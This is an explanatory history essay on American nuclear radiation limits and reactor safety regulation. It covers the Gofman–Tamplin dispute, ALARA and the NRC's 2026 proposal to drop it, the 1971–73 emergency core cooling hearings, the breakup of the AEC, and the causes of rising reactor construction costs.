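In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set the legal radiation limits for American nuclear plants. Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the AEC gradually damaged its credibility on safety by putting weapons and promotion first. The AEC also paid for most American research on radiation hazards, including the work of John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin at the Livermore laboratory in California.

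Tamplin had already quarrelled with an AEC official over an estimate of infant deaths from fallout. Dean Abrahamson, a University of Minnesota professor who was campaigning for stricter limits at a new reactor in Monticello, then arranged for Tamplin to speak at two public meetings on nuclear power. In the autumn of 1969, Gofman and Tamplin announced at an engineering symposium in San Francisco that the permitted dose could cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year.

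To make the estimate, they assumed that every American received the full population limit of 0.17 rad a year for life, and they scaled down the cancer risk seen in people exposed to high doses. (For the radiation that matters here, a rad and a rem are about equal.) About 200 million Americans would together receive 34 million person-rads a year, so 17,000 cases implies one cancer for every 2,000 person-rads. They later raised the figure to 32,000, which implies about one for every 1,060. They first asked for a tenfold cut in the limit, then for a limit of zero after the dispute turned bitter.

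AEC staff objected to both parts of the calculation. Scaling down from high doses assumed that radiation received slowly did as much damage as the same amount received at once, and there were strong signs that it did less. Other experts had estimated a much lower risk from the same data. The staff also saw no way for the whole country to receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. Gofman and Tamplin had conceded that actual exposure was far below 0.17 rad.

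The AEC's figures on emissions supported the staff. Plant operators calculated releases as if someone stood at the fence all day, every day. Even so, in 1968 seven of the eleven operating power reactors released less than 3 percent of the limit for radioactivity in liquids, and nine released less than 1 percent of the limit for gases. The worst plant reached 57 percent of the limit for gases. AEC commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants then operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory complained of a "fictitious dose" delivered to a "fictitious population".

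Bond was right about the dose, but Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of the harm per unit of dose has proved more accurate than their critics expected. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1972 that 0.17 rem a year to the whole population might cause between about 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually. The BEIR VII figure of one cancer per thousand person-rem would give 34,000 cases, slightly more than their second estimate. Their calculation was therefore a defensible estimate of the harm if everyone received the legal limit. It was a poor guide to the harm nuclear plants were actually causing, and most newspaper readers could not have known which of the two it described.

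### Why the AEC cut its limits anyway

The AEC's regulatory staff had wanted stricter rules before Gofman and Tamplin spoke out. In July 1968 Forrest Western, who ran the division responsible for radiation standards, drafted a requirement that plants keep releases "as low as practicable". He was concerned that exposure from the growing number of reactors might add to exposure from colour televisions, air travel and other sources. In January 1969 Ernest Tsivoglou, a consultant to Minnesota's pollution agency, recommended limits for the Monticello plant that were an estimated 2 or 3 percent of the AEC's.

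By early 1970 the AEC's commissioners had approved lower numerical limits. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, made them drop the numbers, and the proposal they announced that March used only the phrase "as low as practicable" instead. Eighty people and organisations commented, and most favoured tighter rules. Twenty-five asked for numerical limits, and nineteen of those were utilities or manufacturers. Westinghouse, which built reactors, predicted that the phrase would create uncertainty for designers and major disagreements with regulators over its meaning.

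In June 1971 the AEC proposed numerical design objectives after all. A plant would meet them if a person living at its boundary received no more than about 5 millirem a year. The legal limit of 500 millirem stayed in force, but the AEC said it would take action against plants that missed the objectives in normal operation, so the effective limit fell about a hundredfold. Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for a tenfold reduction. The AEC scientists who spent months rebutting them seem not to have known what their regulatory colleagues were planning.

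Representative Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, again threatened to withdraw his support, but this time the commissioners went ahead. By then, Gofman and Tamplin had testified in the Senate and appeared on radio and television and in the *National Enquirer*. The governor of Minnesota and the attorney general of Vermont had cited them. Livermore had transferred eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes that the transfers were retaliation. The transfers made it look as if Tamplin was being punished for telling the truth.

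The specialists' rebuttals, by contrast, had little effect on the public. Gofman and Tamplin could state their claim in a sentence, while an answer had to cover dose rates, plant boundaries and the difference between a limit and an actual emission. The answer also came from an agency whose job included promoting nuclear power. Twenty-nine radiation experts complained to Holifield that an adequate reply would be too long and technical for the press.

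By then the AEC also had a rival, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which President Nixon had created in 1970 and given authority over radiation standards outside plant boundaries. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, wanted to announce a reduction first to establish his agency's credibility. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, argued that waiting would hurt the AEC. The reduction would also cost little, since most plants already met the new objectives.

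Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, denied that Gofman and Tamplin had anything to do with the change. Several utility executives thought the agency had "capitulated" to them. Walker's view, which seems right, is that the staff believed in the change, but the commissioners would probably not have defied the Joint Committee without pressure to prove that their rules were adequate. The two scientists had a good deal of influence on the rule's timing but little on its content, which followed from Western's work. If they had kept quiet, the EPA might well have brought about a similar cut within a few years. As for whether someone else could have played their part, Abrahamson was already making the same demand, but unlike them he did not work for a laboratory that the AEC funded.

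In 1975 the NRC, which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work, adopted a version of the numbers and changed "practicable" to "reasonably achievable".

### The 2025 order and the NRC's answer

The vagueness that Westinghouse complained about in 1970 is now the main official argument against ALARA. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to telling motorists on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA as part of a wider revision of its regulations, and specifically to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary.

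The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would keep the linear model and drop ALARA. The agency had been instructed to reconsider the no-threshold assumption but could not find a better one for either heredity or cancer. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use in regulation. It cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year.

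The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the successor to the international committee of 1934, acknowledges that studies of exposed people cannot establish the risk at very low doses, but it still uses the linear model. It also recommends a stricter limit for workers than the American one, an average of 2 rem a year over five years. Its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said in 2018 that the science had not changed enough to alter most of the numerical limits, except possibly the one for the lens of the eye. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions based on hormesis, the theory that small doses are beneficial, which Calabrese has championed for decades. It found that no authoritative scientific body supported using hormesis as a basis for regulation.

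Some specialists want to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. In a July 2025 report described by Reason, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory recommended raising the public limit to 500 millirem a year, five times the present one, and keeping the worker limit at 5 rem. They argued that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10 rem received slowly. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, likewise holds that effects observed below about 10 rem are not statistically different from zero. But the linear model also predicts effects too small to detect at such doses, so the lack of detectable harm is better evidence that the risk is small than that it is absent.

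The NRC's case against ALARA is based on experience with the rule. In 2021 the agency defended it as requiring reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says that description is still correct, but that practice has drifted and operators feel obliged to make any available reduction. The amount they will spend to avoid a given dose varies widely and is generally far above the value the NRC recommends. The proposal would replace ALARA with a series of dose levels below the limits, each of which would trigger specific protective measures.

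The basic limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but with new exceptions. Some workers could exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed under a set limit, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. The proposal also sets a 25-millirem threshold for releases from plants, which alarmed some participants at a public meeting. David Garmon of the NRC's staff, quoted by ASNT (2026), an association for industrial inspectors, replied that the threshold only determined when a plant must report its releases and that operators would still have to monitor them down to zero.

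The agency's draft analysis puts the measurable savings to industry at about $9.5 million a year. That is a small sum for a principle that the same document blames for "significant economic costs", although the estimate leaves out benefits the NRC could not quantify. (Whether regulation made American reactors unaffordable is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

Trump's order seems to have been necessary for this change, since the NRC had turned down a request to remove ALARA only five years earlier and cites the order as its opportunity to act. The order had much less effect on LNT, which the agency would have needed new evidence to reject. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) points out that keeping the model also makes the rule easier to defend legally, because the NRC had reached the same conclusion after its 2015–2021 review and little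 new evidence had appeared since.

Specialists disagree about what operators will do without ALARA. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that removing it would take away companies' incentive to maintain practices that protected workers and the public. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the principle "a fair idea" that had in practice led to ever stricter measures. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, promised in WTOP's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) that plants would keep looking for ways to reduce doses. Plants have a financial reason to do so, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. That incentive is weaker for radiation released off site, where the people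 exposed are not employees. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and by late November the NRC had apparently not issued a final rule.

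## The emergency cooling hearings and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission

In June 1971 the AEC proposed to cut the limits on the small amounts of radioactivity that plants release in normal operation. That same month it was trying to settle a question about the far larger release that could follow if a reactor's core melted. Critics outside the agency were not satisfied with its answer, and many of its own specialists doubted it too. Less than four years later the AEC no longer existed, but that timing alone does not show that the people who exposed those doubts brought it down.

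### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A large reactor of the early 1970s held about a hundred tons of uranium in ceramic pellets, stacked inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes known as cladding. Water flowed between the tubes under high pressure and carried the heat away to make electricity. It kept the cladding at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, while the centres of the pellets reached 4,000. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, because it needs water to slow the neutrons. But splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that keep decaying, and in a reactor that has run for some time, the heat from that decay is enough to melt the core.

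The emergency core cooling system is backup equipment that has about a minute after such a break to flood the core with fresh water. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter sympathetic to the AEC's critics, if the system failed, the molten fuel would burn through the steel reactor vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor beneath it within about a day.

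The AEC had once counted on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactivity in any accident. In 1967 a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that a melted core in one of the new, larger plants might breach the containment. Walker and Wellock explain that protecting the public then depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on emergency cooling, with which engineers had very little experience.

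In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho ran four small experiments. Their model core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and they heated it electrically. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected the emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

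The model did not closely resemble a power plant. It had a single loop of pipe, whereas commercial reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The failure to predict the result was a more serious problem. Manufacturers relied on computer programs to show that their emergency systems would work, and the experiment cast doubt on those programs. One of the scientists involved, quoted by Walker, felt "pretty sure" of being able to flood a real core but could not put a number on the margin of safety.

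Early in 1971, Oak Ridge reported a second problem: cladding could swell by more than 100 percent as it heated, which might block the channels between the tubes. The industry's tests had put the swelling at no more than 60 percent. Manufacturers also said that cladding would stay intact up to 2,700 degrees, but in the Oak Ridge tests it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. If brittle cladding shattered and the core collapsed, water could no longer circulate through the core.

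### Milton Shaw and the research budget

The AEC had planned a much better experiment. It was building a small working reactor in Idaho so that researchers could break a pipe on purpose and watch the emergency system respond. In 1967 the contractor expected to start the nuclear tests in 1971. By early 1970 the estimate had slipped to late 1974.

Milton Shaw, an engineer with a reputation as an autocrat, ran the division of the AEC that developed new reactors and paid for research on the safety of existing ones. He caused some of the delay to the test reactor by insisting that it meet strict quality standards, which its builders thought excessive for a reactor designed for accident tests. The contractor also managed the work badly, and a change in the purpose of the tests held up construction for two years.

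Shaw also shifted money toward his main project, the breeder reactor, which would produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed. When the White House budget office refused the increases he wanted, he cut safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to pay for safety research on breeders. Spending on water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Robert Gillette, a reporter for the magazine *Science*, found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC had diverted or left unspent $12 million that Congress had provided for reactor safety.

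Shaw himself probably made little difference to the budget. The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee in Congress both wanted the breeder quickly. Walker thinks only an order from the commissioners could have changed Shaw's priorities, and the commissioners approved of those priorities. Another director with the same instructions and the same shortage of money might well have made similar cuts.

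Shaw seems to have been more personally responsible for how unwelcome findings were treated. J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, later testified that his laboratory had to send its reports to Shaw's office before publication. The contractor had to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real plants. Haire believed Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", at least in the sense he thought his questioner intended, and said that reports should contain facts and not speculation.

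### The interim criteria of June 1971

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, had set up a task force of senior staff to look at unresolved safety questions. In March 1971 he told it to concentrate on emergency cooling and report within a month. Its chairman, the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer, discovered that staff in Idaho had taken the test model apart and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs.

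The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until two of the committee's members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May. By then more than fifty plant applications were under review and several regions were short of electricity. The Joint Committee had scheduled hearings on licensing for 22 June, and President Nixon was promoting the breeder reactor.

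On 19 June, the commissioners announced "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling without waiting for Hanauer's task force, which was still divided over how far to trust the computer programs. The criteria required that, in the worst accident, cladding get no hotter than 2,300 degrees and no more than 1 percent of it react chemically with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing its coolant would miss the core, as it had in Idaho.

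Walker reports that the AEC expected several plants to reduce their peak operating temperatures, and hence their power, by between 2 and 8 percent to meet the criteria. Shaw complained that the criteria were too strict. Critics later called them convenient for the industry because every plant then running or awaiting a licence could meet them, but that overlooks the lost power. Walker does agree with the critics about the timing. He argues that the AEC could have waited for more test data if it had cared mainly about the engineering.

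### From a public notice to a national hearing

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, who had graduated in economics from Harvard the year before, was working on a study of the costs and benefits of different ways to generate electricity. He came across a notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily gazette, that gave the public thirty days to request a hearing on the operating licence for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had mentioned it. Ford wrote to the Boston papers, and the *Globe* ran a short article that left out the deadline.

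A reporter put Ford in touch with James MacKenzie, a physicist who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Researchers and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had started the group in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in weapons and war. Ford persuaded its members to become intervenors in the Pilgrim case, and they filed their petition a few hours before the deadline.

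The UCS first planned to argue about routine emissions and the plant's distance from Boston. It learned of the Idaho tests from a Chicago group, Businessmen for the Public Interest, which was supporting challenges to reactors around Lake Michigan. In July 1971 Ford, MacKenzie, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall and a nuclear engineer, Ian Forbes, published a report claiming that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail". Two national television networks covered it that evening. Kendall later admitted that at the time he was unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of American reactor.

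By October the group had published a critique of the interim criteria. The group objected that the AEC's calculations assumed the core would keep its shape during an accident, although Oak Ridge had found fuel rods swelling and rupturing at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the AEC's limit. In November Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge and were surprised that the laboratory's specialists generally agreed with them. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85 percent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block most of a cooling channel. Oak Ridge's associate director told Shaw that Kendall was using the data properly.

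Ford then took the argument to another licensing case, at Indian Point in New York, where he questioned witnesses on emergency cooling. In December 1971 the Indian Point licensing board told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim criteria. Other boards could have done the same, and every plant might have faced the same long argument. By then the AEC had already announced, on 30 November, a single national hearing on the criteria.

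The AEC first proposed that the hearing be advisory. It then negotiated with lawyers for the Consolidated National Intervenors, a new coalition of environmental groups already fighting individual reactors, and agreed to base its decision on the evidence presented and to allow cross-examination. But it refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses, a right they had in local cases.

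Myron Cherry of Chicago was one of the coalition's lawyers, and Ford was its technical questioner. Industry lawyers objected that Ford had never studied physics in college, and the hearing board admitted him only provisionally.

The hearing opened in January 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Early on, Cherry threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released most of the internal memos he wanted. Others reached him in unmarked envelopes. One of the agency's lawyers accidentally gave Ford a sheet of advice for AEC witnesses, including an instruction never to disagree with established policy.

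### What the AEC's own experts said

The memos showed that the interim criteria had faced strong opposition inside the AEC. On 1 June 1971, less than three weeks before the announcement, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed the performance of safety systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, wrote to Hanauer's task force objecting to basing licences on the computer programs at all. They said the programs could not predict an emergency system's performance with enough confidence. On the witness stand, Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and said some reduction in reactor power was desirable until better experimental data were available.

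Cherry asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben, who had worked under Rosen, reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the calculations were 20 percent lower, which was within the uncertainty of the measurements, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

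Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, had studied how fuel rods fail until the AEC stopped funding the work in June 1971. His written testimony was bland, but under questioning he said that many colleagues shared his reservations about the criteria. When Cherry asked for evidence, he read out twenty-eight names from the AEC's laboratories and headquarters. One was William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge and had already written to the AEC that he and his staff were not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling.

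Some of these witnesses took a risk by speaking. Rosen lost his post as the hearing began and was given an advisory one, and Colmar had asked for a transfer. Haire moved to another job after testifying, though officially this was not a punishment. But James Schlesinger, who had become AEC chairman in August 1971, telephoned the director of Oak Ridge to ask that its witnesses give their views without reservation.

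Shaw's own testimony went badly. Ford asked him about a heat transfer formula in the criteria, and Shaw could not say whether it described steady or changing conditions. He could not name any document he had consulted, and said he had relied on more than twenty years of experience. The trade paper *Nucleonics Week* reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" him.

Kendall survived nearly two weeks of cross-examination in August 1972. When a lawyer for Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, asked sarcastically whether anyone knew more about emergency cooling than he and Ford did, Kendall said that many of the AEC's specialists did, but that they could not speak freely and nobody heard them.

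The Chicago group told the UCS about the Idaho tests, and the *Post* published the story in May 1971, so emergency cooling would have come up in licensing cases without Ford. It is less clear who else would have drawn out the AEC's experts. Rosen and Colmar had put their objections in writing before the criteria came out, with no apparent effect. They needed someone to question them in public, and Ford and Kendall had learned enough to help Cherry ask the right questions. The law also mattered a great deal, because without cross-examination and the Freedom of Information Act, Ford, Kendall and Cherry would have had much less evidence to use.

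### The final rule of 1973

In the autumn of 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling dispute and proceed with seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the agency had used the national hearing mainly to keep the subject out of local ones.

When the hearing ended, most manufacturers wanted the interim criteria weakened, while Ford and Kendall argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all. The regulatory staff proposed slightly stricter criteria, which the commissioners essentially adopted on 28 December 1973. The final rule lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important, but Kendall called them largely "cosmetic" because they did not supply the missing experiments.

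The hearing therefore seems to have added some margin of safety, and it may have stopped the manufacturers from getting a weaker rule. It did not show that the systems would fail. Walker writes that the open questions eventually proved resolvable with time, money and effort. The UCS was right that the AEC could not show in 1971 that emergency cooling would work, but the evidence did not support its claim that the systems were likely to fail.

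### Calvert Cliffs and the new chairmen

A separate group of campaigners had meanwhile beaten the AEC in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their activities. The AEC interpreted the act narrowly, planning to rely on other agencies' environmental standards and to have its licensing boards consider environmental issues only if someone raised them.

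Three environmental organisations challenged this policy over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, was thirty-two and had little experience of environmental law. He advised them to start by petitioning the AEC, which was cheaper than a major lawsuit. After the agency turned them down, they went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 23 July 1971 the court ruled against the AEC on every major point. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC itself had to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits. Price estimated that the decision affected eighty-three reactors, and by some forecasts it would halt licensing for up to a year.

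Roisman's suit mattered, but someone else would probably have brought one like it. The Natural Resources Defense Council had made similar objections, and the AEC's lawyers had warned from the start that the agency might lose. Roisman attributed the outcome partly to luck in the choice of judges.

Schlesinger took over a few weeks after the ruling and announced that the AEC would not appeal. He had little to gain from appealing, since a reversal was unlikely and the Joint Committee also favoured compliance. His speech to nuclear executives that October was more of a personal choice. He told them not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" and described the agency as a referee. He also replaced Price.

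But Schlesinger protected Shaw. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, tried to take safety research away from Shaw's division, and Schlesinger sided with the senior members of the Joint Committee who opposed the change. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, succeeded Schlesinger in early 1973. That May she pushed through much the same change, and Shaw resigned a few weeks later at her demand.

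This comes close to the comparison needed for Greenstein's second test, because two people in the same post made opposite decisions about the same official. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time Ray acted, Shaw had embarrassed himself in public and the Joint Committee had new members who supported her.

### Nader's campaign and the courts

Ralph Nader became interested in reactor safety in late 1971 but waited to get involved until he had studied it. The hearing record and talking with Ford and Kendall in person persuaded him, and he joined them in January 1973. He repeated the UCS's arguments in speeches, press conferences and television appearances, giving the group a national spokesman whom voters already knew.

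Nader had less success in court. In 1973 he and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop twenty plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). A judge dismissed the case that June, partly because the plaintiffs had not gone to the AEC first. The AEC then refused to shut the plants down or reduce their power, and on 30 May 1975 the federal appeals court upheld its refusal. The court found that the AEC's reliance on the criteria was neither arbitrary nor in conflict with the agency's own regulations (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975). The same court had upheld the licence for Pilgrim, Ford's original target, in June 1974.

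Roisman represented the challengers in both the Calvert Cliffs case and *Nader v. NRC*, and Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the 1975 opinion, had sat on the Calvert Cliffs panel. The different results probably had more to do with the questions before the court than with the people involved. In 1971 the judges had to decide whether the AEC was following procedures set by Congress. In 1975 Nader was in effect asking the court to overrule the agency's technical judgement, which courts are usually reluctant to do.

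### Why Congress split the AEC

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave regulation to the new NRC and research and development to the new Energy Research and Development Administration.

Ford testified in 1972 that the AEC's legal duty to promote nuclear power had left its regulatory staff with divided loyalties. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* concludes that no single agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power, and that an independent regulator would probably have dealt with emergency cooling much earlier. Shaw's role supports this argument, since he was responsible for developing the breeder and also decided how much to spend on the safety of earlier reactor designs. But the chapter was written before Congress split the AEC, so it is better evidence of what the campaigners wanted than of why Congress acted.

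The NRC's historians, Walker and Wellock, put more weight on energy. They trace the idea of separate agencies to shortly after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It gained support as opposition to nuclear power and complaints from the industry grew, and it became urgent after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Nixon then asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. Walker is also more generous to the AEC's regulators than the campaigners were. He points out that they had kept reactors out of large cities and imposed other requirements over the industry's protests, although he agrees that the duty to promote nuclear power influenced their decisions.

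Energy politics explains the timing of the AEC's breakup better than the campaign does. The cooling hearing had exposed the agency's divisions by the spring of 1972, but President Nixon asked for a split only when fuel was short, and his purpose was nearly the opposite of Daniel Ford's. Nader's first national conference of nuclear opponents, Critical Mass '74, met in November 1974, the month after President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the agency. In Kingdon's terms, the embargo opened a policy window for a proposal that was some twenty years old.

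The campaigners still did much to make that proposal acceptable. The hearing gave members of Congress specific examples of the conflict of interest's effects, in the words of the AEC's own staff. The campaigners had also helped cause the delays that Nixon wanted to end, because the Calvert Cliffs ruling had nearly halted licensing. Without the campaigners, Congress would probably still have reorganised the government's energy research after the embargo, but it would have had less reason to create a separate agency for safety regulation.

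Walker and Wellock argue that the main difference once the NRC opened in January 1975 was that officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer override the regulators' safety judgements so easily.

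## Whether regulators and campaigners caused the decline of American nuclear construction

American utilities ordered no new reactors from 1979 through the end of the century. Some supporters of nuclear power blame the regulators and the campaigners, because the orders stopped less than four years after the NRC opened and about a decade after organised opposition began. If they are right, the lawyers who won the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the critics of emergency cooling who got a temperature limit lowered by 100 degrees also helped end reactor orders.

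### The case against the regulators

Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear policy, blames the decline on regulators' incentives. He says the AEC's late-1960s plants produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated without harming the public. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and had to consider only safety. Officials with that job have no reason to consider the cost of a delay, or the harm from the coal plants that run in the meantime. Devanney recalls that when he asked Indonesian regulators to weigh coal's hazards against nuclear power's, one answered that coal was not his concern because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney concludes that giving such an agency the final say is "guaranteed stagnation".

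Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, links rising construction times and costs to the regulation that followed two events, the 1971 Calvert Cliffs decision and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors completed under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs took on average over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25 percent more. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Nordhaus thinks the extra steel, concrete and backup equipment that the rules have added to reactor designs are a larger burden than the paperwork.

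The timing is a problem for Devanney's version. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) used licensing records to trace the growth of regulation and found a turning point around 1970, five years before the NRC existed. The number of new staff guides on plant design and construction peaked at 36 in 1973, although some explained older rules. The AEC was therefore tightening its requirements while it still had a duty to promote nuclear power. Splitting the agency may have prolonged the trend, but it cannot have started it.

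Benson's figures for the average length of a licence review fit Nordhaus's account better:

| | Licence issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling | Application pending at the ruling | Application filed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Construction permit** | 14 months | 40 months | 33 months |
| **Operating licence** | 21 months | 46 months | 82 months |

But reviews of construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s, and reviews of operating licences kept getting longer well after the AEC had learned to write environmental statements. Nordhaus also seems to have confused the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs with those that followed Three Mile Island. He lists operator training, control-room indicators and emergency preparedness among the former, but Walker and Wellock describe very similar measures as responses to Three Mile Island.

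Nuclear plant costs had started rising before the Union of Concerned Scientists was founded and before Congress passed the law behind the Calvert Cliffs suit. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an AEC report that put the increase between March 1967 and March 1968 at 15 to 20 percent. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percent, and the rest came from more expensive borrowing, longer schedules and additional safety equipment.

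### Demand, borrowing and unfinished designs

In the 1960s American electricity demand was doubling roughly every ten years, and utilities planned accordingly. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of capacity would expect to need another 10,000 within a decade, the output of ten large reactors. If growth then fell to 3 percent a year, it would need only about 3,400 megawatts more and could cancel six of the ten reactors, even if regulators treated it favorably. Benson lists lower demand forecasts among the main reasons utilities abandoned reactors, along with high real interest rates and costs far over budget.

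Construction delays added more to a plant's cost when interest rates were high. Suppose two reactors each require $1 billion of work, spread evenly over five years for one and ten years for the other. At 5 percent interest, the faster plant costs about $1.1 billion by completion and the slower one $1.26 billion. At 10 percent, the totals are $1.22 billion and $1.59 billion. The same delay adds about $150 million at the lower rate and $370 million at the higher one, so the extra cost cannot be cleanly divided between the regulator who caused the delay and the lender who charged the interest.

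Utilities also moved quickly to much larger plants. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that the cheap reactors ordered between 1964 and 1967 had capacities of 600 to 800 megawatts, and that their prices were a poor guide to the cost of the 1,000-megawatt plants that came after 1970. Manufacturers sold the early plants under "turnkey" contracts, which gave the utility a finished plant for an agreed price. Devanney, in *where did the turnkey contracts go*, uses these plants to show how cheap nuclear power once was, and notes that only one cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. However, the price a utility paid under such a contract may differ from what the manufacturer spent.

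Many companies started building before they had finished the design, and federal licensing allowed it. Under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, a utility needed one licence to build and another to operate, and the AEC required far less technical detail for the first. This suited a young technology because engineers could settle open questions during construction, but it also let new rules force changes to half-built plants. Either complete designs or stable rules would have reduced the financial risk to utilities.

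Campaigners could reduce a utility's income without affecting its safety licence. According to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*, rising electricity bills in the mid-1970s led to closer scrutiny of utilities' capital spending. Consumer advocates took part in hearings before the state commissions that set electricity rates, to undermine the economic case for new reactors. *Nuclear Reactions* also cites a 2021 study by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, which found that after protests near a nuclear plant, state commissions tended to allow its owner a lower rate of return.

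### What the cost studies measured

Engineers usually expect a design to get cheaper to build with repetition. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built standard designs, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them.

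The team then used federal cost accounts for one Westinghouse design to compare 61 items between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor was the same. The federal database's own 1988 explanation largely supports Nordhaus. It attributed the increase to multiplying safety rules, constant redesign and rework, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the resulting low morale.

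Interviews with construction workers indicated that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials and tools had not arrived, work areas were overcrowded or different trades had conflicting schedules. Productivity fell five or six times faster on nuclear sites than in American construction generally, with the sharpest drop between 1979 and 1980.

To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety personnel interrupting the work and a similar share to research and development, including a new Westinghouse design with a much thicker steel shell. They attributed most of the rest to worsening performance on site, which no regulation had directly required.

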